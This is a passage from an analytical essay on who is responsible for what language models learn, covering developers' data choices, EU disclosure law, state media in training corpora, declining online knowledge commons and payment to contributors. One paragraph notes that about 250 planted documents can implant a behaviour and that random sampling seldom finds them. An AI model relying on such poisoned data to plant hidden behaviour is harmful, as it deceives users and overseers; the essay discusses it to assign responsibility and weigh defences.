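The first premise is partly true, since a model can't learn a fact its training never supplied. But a model can generate falsehoods that appear in no document, such as invented birthdays, because pretraining rewards plausible text. Post-training can also make models with the same pretraining behave very differently.

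A defender could count the rewards and ratings as data too. That saves the first premise but undermines the second, because developers commission the ratings and choose the rewards. They also produce much of the text, such as the synthetic part of the pretraining data in *K2-Horizon* and the ethical advice that Anthropic had Claude write for its own training. A developer who instructs a model to write training text is at least partly responsible for the result, much as a publisher is for a book it commissions.

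Developers can't rewrite the web, but they can change the corpus they train a model on. They can check material before including it, even if they didn't write it.

### Cause, control, foresight and blame

Suppose a model tells people that antibiotics cure colds. This is false because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. Suppose also that 100,000 pages in the developer's crawl take a position on this, and 60,000 of them are wrong.

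Everyone who wrote those 60,000 pages contributed to the false answer, but deleting any one page would not have changed it. The developer's decision to train on the crawl unchecked did make a difference by itself. The developer also had far more control, because it could change the whole collection rather than a single page.

Developers were also better placed to foresee the error than whoever posted the myth. Someone who posted it on a forum in 2009 could hardly have expected to help train a chatbot. A developer in 2026 has known since at least *TruthfulQA* (2021) that models repeat popular misconceptions, so it could have foreseen errors of this kind, even if it didn't foresee this particular answer.

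Besides cause, control and foresight, blame requires that the developer failed to take a precaution that was worth the effort and expense. If a developer tests a model on thousands of common medical questions and fixes the errors it finds but misses a rare error, it has helped to cause a false answer but may not deserve blame.

A developer who isn't liable for a rare error may still owe something to the people affected. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) distinguishes liability for an action from a duty of care for a task and from an obligation to justify one's conduct to the people it affects. The developer should still correct the error and explain how it got through. The developer also can't pass the responsibility to the model. Buddeberg notes that most philosophers in this debate think AI systems can't bear responsibility,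 because they lack prerequisites such as freedom.

### One myth and six choices

A developer makes at least six choices that affect the model's answers about antibiotics, starting with which sources to use and how to filter them. The table continues the invented example.

| Training text | True pages | False pages | Share that is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole crawl | 40,000 | 60,000 | 40% |
| Crawl plus 40,000 pages of medical reference text | 80,000 | 60,000 | 57% |
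| Crawl after a style filter that keeps 10% of true pages and 15% of false ones | 4,000 | 9,000 | 31% |
| Crawl after a fact-checking filter that removes three quarters of false pages | 40,000 | 15,000 | 73% |

In this example, the style filter makes the corpus worse because the people who spread the myth write well. A developer who checked only the quality of the prose would think the corpus had improved.

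The third choice is the training objective. A model that matches the frequencies in the whole crawl gives the false answer 60% of the time, and nearly always when sampled at a low temperature. Post-training on answers by doctors could reverse this without removing any pages from the crawl, while post-training on the preferences of people who believe the myth would reinforce it.

Developers also influence whether a model guesses by how they score its answers. Suppose a model gives a myth a 60% chance of being true. If wrong answers lose no points, it should state the myth. Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers so that a model does better to answer only when its confidence is above a stated threshold. With a threshold of 75%, this model should say it doesn't know. The rule wouldn't help if the model were 90% sure of the myth, because it would still do better to answer.

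The fifth choice is what to document. A pharmacy chain that builds a chatbot on the model can test the chatbot and give it instructions, but the chain can't inspect the pretraining text. If the developer tells the chain that nobody has checked the model's medical answers, the chain can foresee errors and share responsibility for preventing them. Otherwise, more of the responsibility stays with the developer.

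The last choice is when to release the model. Passing ordinary medical benchmarks may not be enough to justify a release, since the models that Alber and colleagues trained on misinformation did as well on them as models trained without it. A developer could test the model directly on common misconceptions, and delay the release or restrict medical use until it passes. After release, each user report of an error makes that error easier to foresee, so a developer that was blameless at first may become responsible as reports accumulate.

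### The developers' replies

Developers can point out that nobody can read an entire modern corpus. At 300 tokens a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, one person would need about 420,000 years to read the 15.1 trillion pretraining tokens of *K2-Horizon*.

A developer can find a common myth, such as the claim that antibiotics cure colds, without reading all the data. They could search for pages that mention antibiotics and colds, then have people or a model judge a random thousand of them. If 60% of those pages were false, the sample would almost always give a figure between about 57% and 63%.

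A developer has a much stronger excuse for missing harmful text if someone planted it. As few as 250 documents can be enough to implant a simple behaviour, and a random sample of a million documents from a corpus of a billion has only a 22% chance of containing even one of them. The excuse is good if the developer took sensible precautions, at least until someone reports the problem.

Much of the evidence supports another reply, that nobody can predict what a given piece of text will do to a model. AI researchers were poor judges of which pages make good training data, and some abusive forum posts made models easier to detoxify later. However, developers can often measure an effect before release even when they can't predict it. Drug companies run trials because they can't work out every side effect from a molecule's structure.

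A model may misbehave in situations that nobody thought to test. This can excuse a developer for a surprising failure, but it is a poor excuse when a model repeats a popular medical myth, because the developer could have foreseen that error and tested for it.

The objection that filters can silence minorities is harder to answer. If the developer keeps only health pages that agree with official sources, that removes the antibiotics myth, but it also removes patients' accounts of things that doctors haven't yet recorded. First-hand accounts are valuable on subjects such as autism, where older models did worse than people on some myths.

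A developer may have good reason to leave some false pages in and correct the model in post-training, or to label pages by source. But leaving the crawl unfiltered favours whoever writes most online, and Buddeberg, drawing on a study of AI workers, points out that some social groups are already underrepresented in the data. The objection to filtering is a reason to filter carefully and to explain the filter to the people it affects, but it doesn't show that the developer had no choice.

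Finally, a developer might say that competition leaves it no time for any of this. Buddeberg discusses the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argues that if responsibility means only individual liability, people can excuse themselves by claiming ignorance or powerlessness in a competitive market. The excuse has some truth to it, because a company that delays a release for better checks may lose customers to one that doesn't, and this is a reason for rules that bind all the competitors.

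### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and for high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants. As the European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out, providers of general-purpose models must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build the model into their own systems
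- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

The first two duties don't apply to open-source models whose parameters are public, unless the model poses "systemic risks". The summary is compulsory for open-source models too.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duty to publish a summary began on 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

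The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a compulsory form for the summary, with guidance. The table compares the summary with the technical documentation, which the authorities can request but the public can't. The right-hand column draws on Springlex's *Annex 11*, an unofficial copy of the relevant annex.

| | Public summary | Technical documentation |
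|---|---|---|
| Sources | Large public datasets, and the top 10% of internet domains the provider scraped, by amount of content | Type and origin of the data, and how the provider obtained and selected them |
| Amount | One of three very broad ranges | Number of data points |
| Filtering | Measures to remove illegal content | Curation methods, and measures to detect unsuitable sources and biases |
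| Objective | No question about it | What the model is designed to optimise for |

The notice says the public form doesn't require developers to disclose the exact mix of sources. To protect trade secrets, the form also excludes data selection meant to make a model more capable. A doctor investigating the antibiotics myth might therefore learn that the developer had scraped a certain health forum, but not that a filter had favoured its pages. The choices that matter most for responsibility are mainly recorded in the confidential documents.

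None of these duties requires the training text to be true, though the rule for high-risk systems comes closer. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, it requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors" for the system's intended purpose. Providers must also examine where the data came from, what they are supposed to measure, what is missing, and whether biases could harm people. The rule probably wouldn't cover a general chatbot that repeats a myth about colds, because it applies only to systems that count as high-risk.

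The EU AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

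A rule in the same amendment contradicts the "only reflects its data" defence. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems made for that purpose. It also covers any system for which such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", if the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards. The examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data. A provider can therefore break the law without intending the result or having made any of the original images. The test depends on what the provider could foresee and control, but it applies only to this kind of harm.

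### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers for openness on 100 yes-or-no indicators, 20 of which concern how a company acquired and processed its data and what the data contain. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Seven of the best-known developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, averaged 36.

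Training data was one of the topics companies disclosed least about. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on, so outsiders can't tell how much of a high score comes from questions that were in the training data.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but the fall overstates the decline in transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) raised the standard for several indicators and added new ones. Companies were also less cooperative, and only 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before.

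The EU's compulsory summaries allow a more recent check. By December 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* had found 80 of them and graded 64 for transparency and usefulness, from A+ to F. The lab, at Trinity College Dublin, also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but for which it could find none. It calls that list preliminary, and some of the models may share a summary with a related model.

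| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

The AI Accountability Lab's grades reflect its own judgment of what the law requires, and the lab campaigns for fuller disclosure, but some of the gaps it found don't depend on that judgment. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the form asks for them. Most providers mentioned Common Crawl without giving the version, so nobody could look up which pages the model might have learned from. Some wrote only that they "may" use a certain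 measure to filter illegal content.

Even a complete answer may reveal little. Kieran Maynard compared the amounts of text declared for 11 models and found that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.5 and SmolLM3-3B, an open model with only 3 billion parameters, were all in the same range of "more than 10 trillion tokens".

PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic under a California law were similarly general, with broad descriptions but no details of particular datasets. The law requires only a "high-level summary", so these filings may comply.

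The EU has started to enforce its rules. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists cybersecurity, safety and copyright as the subjects of the requests, but not the accuracy of training data.

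### Documenting a dataset

In 2018 Gebru and colleagues suggested that every dataset should have a datasheet, like those that come with electronic components. It would explain why people made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for and who maintains it. In the same year Bender and Friedman proposed "data statements" for collections of language, which also describe the speakers and the people who labelled the text, so a reader could see, for instance, that a dialect was missing.

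More recent proposals also cover the people who supply the text. The Open Source Initiative's *Reimagining data for Open Source AI* introduces a white paper, written with the think tank Open Future, that calls for stewards to look after shared data and for clearer ways for authors to state how others may use their work. It notes that many models described as open lack clear information about where their data came from.

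Developers have reasons to keep some of this private. Detailed records could help competitors copy a successful data mixture, or help copyright holders sue. But *Olmo 3* and *K2-Horizon* came with their training data, so full disclosure is possible for at least some developers.

Later filtering can reverse the balance of true and false pages, so a datasheet written when the text is first collected would not be enough to explain the antibiotics answer. The developer would also need to record how many true and false pages there were before and after each filter, how the model did on tests of common medical myths, and why it was released with any remaining errors. The developer could do this for a few hundred dangerous questions, though not for every possible one. Mohri and colleagues made similar counts for several exam subjects with a keyword search and a small language model, so cost is unlikely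 to be the main obstacle.

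## What societies are responsible for

A developer can only choose from text that exists and that it can obtain. Governments, publishers and millions of volunteers determine what text is available, and until recently they had only human readers in mind. When a government scripts the news, or when nobody writes about a subject, a model's answers can have the same slant or gap, including its answers to people in other countries who never saw the original pages.

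### State media in the training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this process in six studies, five of them about China. It starts with two collections of what it calls state-coordinated media: 530,694 articles that newspapers printed at the central government's direction, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches official ideology.

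In the first study, they searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public corpus drawn from Common Crawl, for documents that shared long runs of wording with these articles. About 3.1 million of the 189 million documents (1.64%) matched, 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the text.

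Companies don't publish their training data, so the second study looked for traces of it. The team took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state articles and gave commercial models the first ten words of each. The models completed 3% to 10% of the phrases almost word for word, at least as often as they completed phrases common elsewhere on the Chinese web. The wording was probably in their training data, though it didn't necessarily come from the official pages.

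The third study is the only one that changed what a model learned from. The team continued pretraining separate copies of Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters and very little Chinese in its training data, on different Chinese text. One copy got scripted news, another got unscripted state-controlled news on similar topics, and a third got ordinary web pages. All the copies then had the same instruction tuning in English. After 6,400 scripted articles, the copy trained on scripted news gave a more pro-government answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes. After 64,000 scripted articles, the scripted-news copy answered "China is a democratic country", while the copy trained on ordinary web pages still called it autocratic. The training also affected answers in other languages,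 most strongly those that share characters with Chinese, such as Japanese.

This experiment shows that such text can change a model's answers, but it probably exaggerates the effect. The last text a model is trained on tends to influence it most, and in a commercial model's training data the same articles would be scattered through a far larger corpus.

The next two studies therefore tested commercial models by asking them the same questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, with both answers shown in the same language to hide which language the question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. When a language model judged the answers, the figure was higher for larger models, at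 88.2% for Claude Opus and 68.8% for the smaller Claude Sonnet. The pattern also held for about 950 questions that real people had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

These two studies changed the language of the question, not the training data. Ordinary people writing in Chinese may think better of China than people writing in English do, and that alone could produce a gap. The sixth study helps here by comparing 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. Where the press was less free, models were more favourable to the government in the national language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, the difference was close to zero or slightly reversed. If patriotism were the whole explanation, those countries should show the gap too.

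The team stresses that this last result is correlational. Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much text their people put online. But the result held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison, and it did not appear when the questions were about the United States or China instead of the country itself. Waight and colleagues also repeated the main audits with newer models and reported on a companion website a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers. The studies are good evidence that state media influences commercial models. They are much weaker evidence of how large that influence is compared with that of everything else in the corpus.

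A Chinese speaker in Toronto who asks a chatbot in Chinese about the Chinese Communist Party may get an answer shaped by officials with no authority in Canada. Readers of a state newspaper can see who published it, but the chatbot's user may have no way to tell who influenced the answer.

Censorship can have the same effect by removing text. If a corpus has 900 pages critical of a government and 100 official ones, the official share is 10%. If censors remove 800 of the critical pages, it rises to 50%. Democracies can also increase state media's share by accident. Waight and colleagues point out that independent newspapers increasingly put their work behind paywalls or sue AI companies for using it, while state outlets, which don't depend on subscribers, remain free to read and copy.

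### Languages with little text

The same amount of official text matters more in a language with little other text. If a ministry publishes 10,000 pages in a language that has 40,000 other pages about politics, it supplies 20% of the total, compared with 0.025% in a language that has 40 million other pages. Waight and colleagues therefore expect institutions to have the most influence in languages that are scarce in training data and spoken mainly in one country. This is a hypothesis, but their smaller study of vaccination schedules in over 59 countries supports it. They had to exclude languages that commercial models write too badly to test, so the evidence doesn't cover the speakers who may be worst served.

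A language with many speakers doesn't necessarily have a strong presence online. Wikipedia had over 66 million articles in all languages by December 2025, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Mandarin has the second most speakers in the world and Hindi the third, but their Wikipedia editions rank only eighth and 25th in page views. The Hindi ranking is better evidence because China has blocked Wikipedia since 2019, though page views measure how much people read an edition rather than how much they write for it.

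A model can partly make up for a gap in one language's training data by drawing on other languages, since facts like the boiling point of water are the same in Hindi and English. But knowledge of local law, local crops or how people in a particular place describe pain may exist only in a language with little text, or only in speech. More computing power can't recover that knowledge if nothing in the training data implies it.

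### Who keeps public knowledge up to date

Even thorough documentation needs updating, because software, laws and medical advice change. Volunteers do much of this work on sites such as Wikipedia and the programming forum Stack Overflow. Chatbots trained on both sites can now answer many of the questions that used to bring people there.

Programmers posted 207,000 questions on Stack Overflow in March 2014, its peak, and 1,442 in July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*. AI can't explain all of this decline, since the peak came more than eight years before ChatGPT, as Poleg also points out in *Questions Humans Still Ask*. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) cites an estimate that ChatGPT reduced activity on the site by 25% within six months of its release, relative to similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT is hard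 to use.

A fall in the number of questions isn't necessarily a loss of knowledge, because the ten-thousandth question about how to write a loop adds very little. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 54,600 Stack Overflow questions by difficulty.

| Difficulty | Share of questions before ChatGPT | Share three years after |
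|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33% | 7% |
| Intermediate | 53% | 35% |
| Advanced | 15% | 54% |

The share of easier questions fell mainly in subjects the site had already covered heavily, where one would expect a model to answer well and a new question to add least. But the total number of questions was also shrinking. If the total fell by 90%, the number of advanced questions would have fallen by about 64%, even though their share more than tripled. Han and colleagues' conclusion that complex knowledge persists may therefore be too optimistic.

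The decline of a smaller forum shows how hard it is to assign a cause. On Ethereum Stack Exchange, where programmers discuss a cryptocurrency platform, questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and the typical wait for a first answer rose from about 3 hours to 13. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) notes that the cryptocurrency market slumped at the same time, and that an earlier slump had cut questions by 64% when no chatbots were available. The most experienced members had also mostly stopped answering before ChatGPT appeared.

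Reddit seems not to have had a similar fall, at least at first. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 communities that give factual advice, on subjects such as law and computer problems, with 90 hobby communities. In the six months after ChatGPT's launch, posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the results rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%. This main comparison ends in May 2023, when far fewer people used chatbots. The paper also applied the same analysis to 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and found "effects" as large as those in published studies, because different kinds of community were already growing or shrinking at different rates. This is a serious problem for some earlier estimates. It can't explain away a fall to 1,442 questions a month, but it is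 a reason to be careful about how much of that fall to attribute to AI.

The clearest measurement of AI's effect on Wikipedia's traffic concerns the summaries that Google places above its search results. Google made them standard in the United States in May 2024 but not in Europe until 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses this delay to compare about 500,000 English articles with the same articles in German and French. Visits from search engines to the English versions fell by about 5% relative to the others, or roughly 100 million visits a month. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the effect on people who saw the summaries was presumably larger. News sites may lose more. The paper also cites a two-week experiment with 1,000 people in which the summaries greatly reduced clicks on ordinary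 results.

Wikipedia's total human page views were down by about 8% in 2025, while bots and other programs viewed its pages more than 88 billion times, according to Pew Research Center. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, fears that fewer visitors will mean fewer volunteers and donors. That is plausible because editors usually start as readers, but so far the evidence that people edit less is weaker than the evidence that they visit less.

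AI can also help volunteers write. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) examines WikiVault, an AI writing tool on Korean Wikipedia used mostly by experienced editors who knew the site's rules. A larger encyclopedia gives the community more to check and argue about, so the tool helps in the long run only if new people keep joining and learning to do that work.

### A formal model of decline

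*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how useful AI could erode the knowledge it depends on. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns something about that patient and also adds a little to general medical knowledge. The doctor is rewarded for learning about the patient but hardly at all for adding to general knowledge. If an AI system supplies the answer for that patient, the doctor has less reason to work through the case, and without that work the contribution to general knowledge is lost.

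Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reduce the process to one line:

G′ = (1 − δ)G + λe

G is the stock of general knowledge this year, on a scale from 0 to 1, and G′ is next year's. δ is the share that becomes outdated each year, e is people's average effort, and λ is how much that effort adds.

Suppose δ and λ are both 0.1. The stock of knowledge then settles at the same level as effort, so an effort of 0.8 keeps it at 0.8. When AI arrives, effort drops to 0.5. The stock declines slowly, to 0.77 after one year, and falls below 0.6 in the eleventh. Suppose also that below 0.6 people no longer know enough for study to be worthwhile, and effort drops to 0.2. The decline, which looked mild for ten years, then becomes steep as the stock falls towards 0.2. In the original model, general knowledge can vanish altogether.

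This happens only if people cut their effort sharply. If professional pride or licensing rules kept effort at 0.7, the stock would settle at 0.7 and never reach the threshold. Kallel and El Louadi object that nobody has measured how strongly effort responds to AI, and that the response surely varies, since a surgeon has more reason to keep studying than someone writing a routine report.

They also object that the model gives AI no role in producing general knowledge. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has added a great deal to biology, and the proofs of late 2026 are also general knowledge. In the example above, an AI contribution of only 0.03 a year would keep the stock at 0.8 despite the lower effort. Acemoglu and colleagues do consider data that AI generates without human effort, and find that some knowledge then survives but that the danger remains unless such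 data can fully replace human effort. That condition may one day hold in mathematics, but it is much harder to meet for facts about the world, which somebody has to observe.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, also objects that each generation in the model appears and disappears all at once, with no older people to teach the young. A decline in public discussion may only mean that the same reasoning now takes place in private chats, which would be a loss for anyone who can't read them but wouldn't destroy the knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi know of no study that has observed the whole loop, including its last step, in which AI's answers get worse because people have stopped contributing. The model is best read as describing a risk of unknown size.

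### Sharing responsibility without sharing blame

China's Publicity Department is an easy case because it is an organisation that gives orders and could stop giving them. Its influence on foreign chatbots was probably unintended at first, as Waight and colleagues believe, but now that they have documented it, the department can foresee it.

Responsibility is harder to assign for a gap that nobody chose. A language with eight million speakers might have almost no medical text online because its universities teach medicine in English, its publishers see no market for health books, and its doctors are too busy to write. Each group would be acting reasonably, but the combined result would be chatbots that give poor medical advice in that language. No one would have done anything wrong enough to be blamed, and the speakers would never have acted as a group.

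Iris Marion Young developed an account of responsibility for situations like this, and Buddeberg applies it to AI. Young's example was clothing made in sweatshops. A person who buys a cheap shirt hasn't mistreated anyone, and refusing to buy it would change nothing, but the buyer takes part in and benefits from a system with unjust results. On Young's "social connection model", everyone who takes part in such a system shares a responsibility to work with others to change it. This responsibility is about what people should do next rather than whom to punish for the past. How much each person has to do depends on their position and power. Even the victims share this responsibility, because they have the strongest motive for change and know most about what is wrong.

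In the medical example, the speakers know which advice is wrong or sounds absurd, while the health ministry, the universities and the AI companies have the money. Buddeberg's own examples are mostly about the badly paid workers in East Africa and South-East Asia who label data for AI companies. But Buddeberg also argues that citizens have a responsibility, both as users of AI and as members of the political public.

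One objection is that nobody will carry out a duty that everybody shares. Buddeberg answers by drawing on another philosopher, Karl-Otto Apel, who held that people are jointly responsible for discovering problems and for making sure somebody is assigned to solve them. This helps because citizens can demand that the health ministry have a budget and a deadline for writing medical text, whereas "somebody should write medical text" is useless as an instruction. Buddeberg adds that poor odds of success don't cancel the duty. That may be so, but an ordinary person takes part in hundreds of imperfect systems and has a few spare hours a week, and the theory gives little guidance on which to tackle first.

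The theory also needs a reason to call a gap unjust. There is a strong case for calling it unjust if a language lacks medical text because a colonial government kept that language out of the universities, but nobody has been wronged if a rare hobby has little text because few people care about it.

Another objection is that contributors never agreed to any of this. Someone who answered a question about printers in 2009 was just helping a stranger. Young would reply that the shirt buyer didn't agree either, and that responsibility comes from taking part. But the comparison is weak, because buying the shirt helps keep the sweatshop in business, whereas a good answer about printers improved the public record. If the person who wrote it has any responsibility for the gaps in today's models, it is the same as any other citizen's, or comes from using and benefiting from those models now.

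### What contributors are owed

There is something unpleasant about telling people whose language is underrepresented online that they should write more of it for free so that a company can sell them a better chatbot. The opposite view is that contributors owe nothing, and that AI companies took their work without permission and should seek their consent, credit them or pay them.

Some contributors already act on this view. *Good Question!* (2026) describes research which found that photographers on Unsplash, a site for free pictures, uploaded less and left more often after their work became part of an AI training dataset. Contributors would have bargaining power if they withdrew together, because models depend on them. But they rarely organise, and those who leave individually don't negotiate for anything.

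People who shared their writing for others to learn from can reasonably say that they didn't agree to its use in training chatbots. A student who learned to program from Stack Overflow might later have come back to answer questions, while a chatbot draws readers away from the site. The usual reply is that public text was always free to learn from, and that many contributors chose licences that allow reuse. This has some force, since the student owes those contributors nothing but thanks.

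Of the three claims, consent is the easiest to respect for future text, but it is nearly impossible to obtain for existing text because many authors are anonymous or dead. Credit is feasible when a chatbot looks up a page and can link to it, but much less feasible when an answer reflects thousands of pages used in training. Payments to individual authors could be small. If a company paid a billion dollars for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens and divided it equally by token, someone who had written a thousand answers of 300 tokens each would get $20.

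The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different obligations. A doctor can deserve a fee for translating a health leaflet while the country has a duty to get it translated. Contributors have claims mainly against the companies that copied their work. The duty to fill the gaps falls most heavily on those with the power to do it, including those companies.

### Licences, commons and public money

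Licensing lets the owner of a site charge for the use of its collection without anyone having to trace individual authors, but the money goes to the owner. OpenAI made a deal with Stack Overflow in 2024, and posting there continued to decline, because paying the company gives programmers no reason to post. Reddit signed a deal with Google the same year, and Google's summaries often link to Reddit. Comments in the affected Reddit communities then rose by 12%, according to a study that Ibrahim and Zaki cite. Two sites are too few to be sure, but a licence that requires links may do more to keep people contributing than one that only requires payment.

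Licensing doesn't help a language that has no medical text, because there is nothing to license. It could also make the state-media problem worse. If independent newspapers charge for their articles and government outlets don't, a developer short of money will train on the government's version.

Under commons governance, the people who maintain a body of knowledge set the rules for its use. Volunteers could decide, for example, that companies may copy their site only if they link back to it and help to pay for its servers. This suits Wikipedia, which already has a community used to making rules. It also fits with better pooling of what people learn, the one remedy that always helps in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds in a related model that replacing several specialised collections with a single global one makes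 learning worse on at least one subject, which is a reason to keep such communities separate.

The weakness of a commons is that it depends on people taking part. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) argues that restricting data or offering simple rewards does not address the decline in participation, and that AI providers and forums should cooperate instead of competing. For example, a chatbot that can't answer a question could offer to post it on a forum, which would bring the forum the new and difficult questions it most needs.

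Acemoglu and colleagues also consider limiting AI itself. A policy brief from the MIT Stone Center describes a temporary moratorium on AI agents followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi doubt that these limits could work, since no company wants to make its product worse and countries would have to enforce the cap together. The limits would also deny patients and students better answers now in order to prevent a collapse that may not happen.

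Of these remedies, only public funding can easily pay for text that neither a market nor volunteers would produce. A government could pay doctors to write and check health information in the neglected language, record what older speakers know, and release it all for anyone to use. At $200 a page, 20,000 pages would cost $4 million, which is small by the standards of AI. At 500 tokens a page, they would come to 10 million tokens, less than a millionth of a large pretraining corpus. That may be too little text to make a model fluent, but a chatbot could look the pages up.

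The danger is that whoever pays for the content may also dictate it, and Waight and colleagues' findings show how far such content can spread. Public broadcasters and research councils offer a partial solution, because the government sets their budget but doesn't approve each programme or paper. A health ministry could similarly leave the wording to doctors, publish who wrote and paid for each page, and let patients object publicly when a page is wrong.
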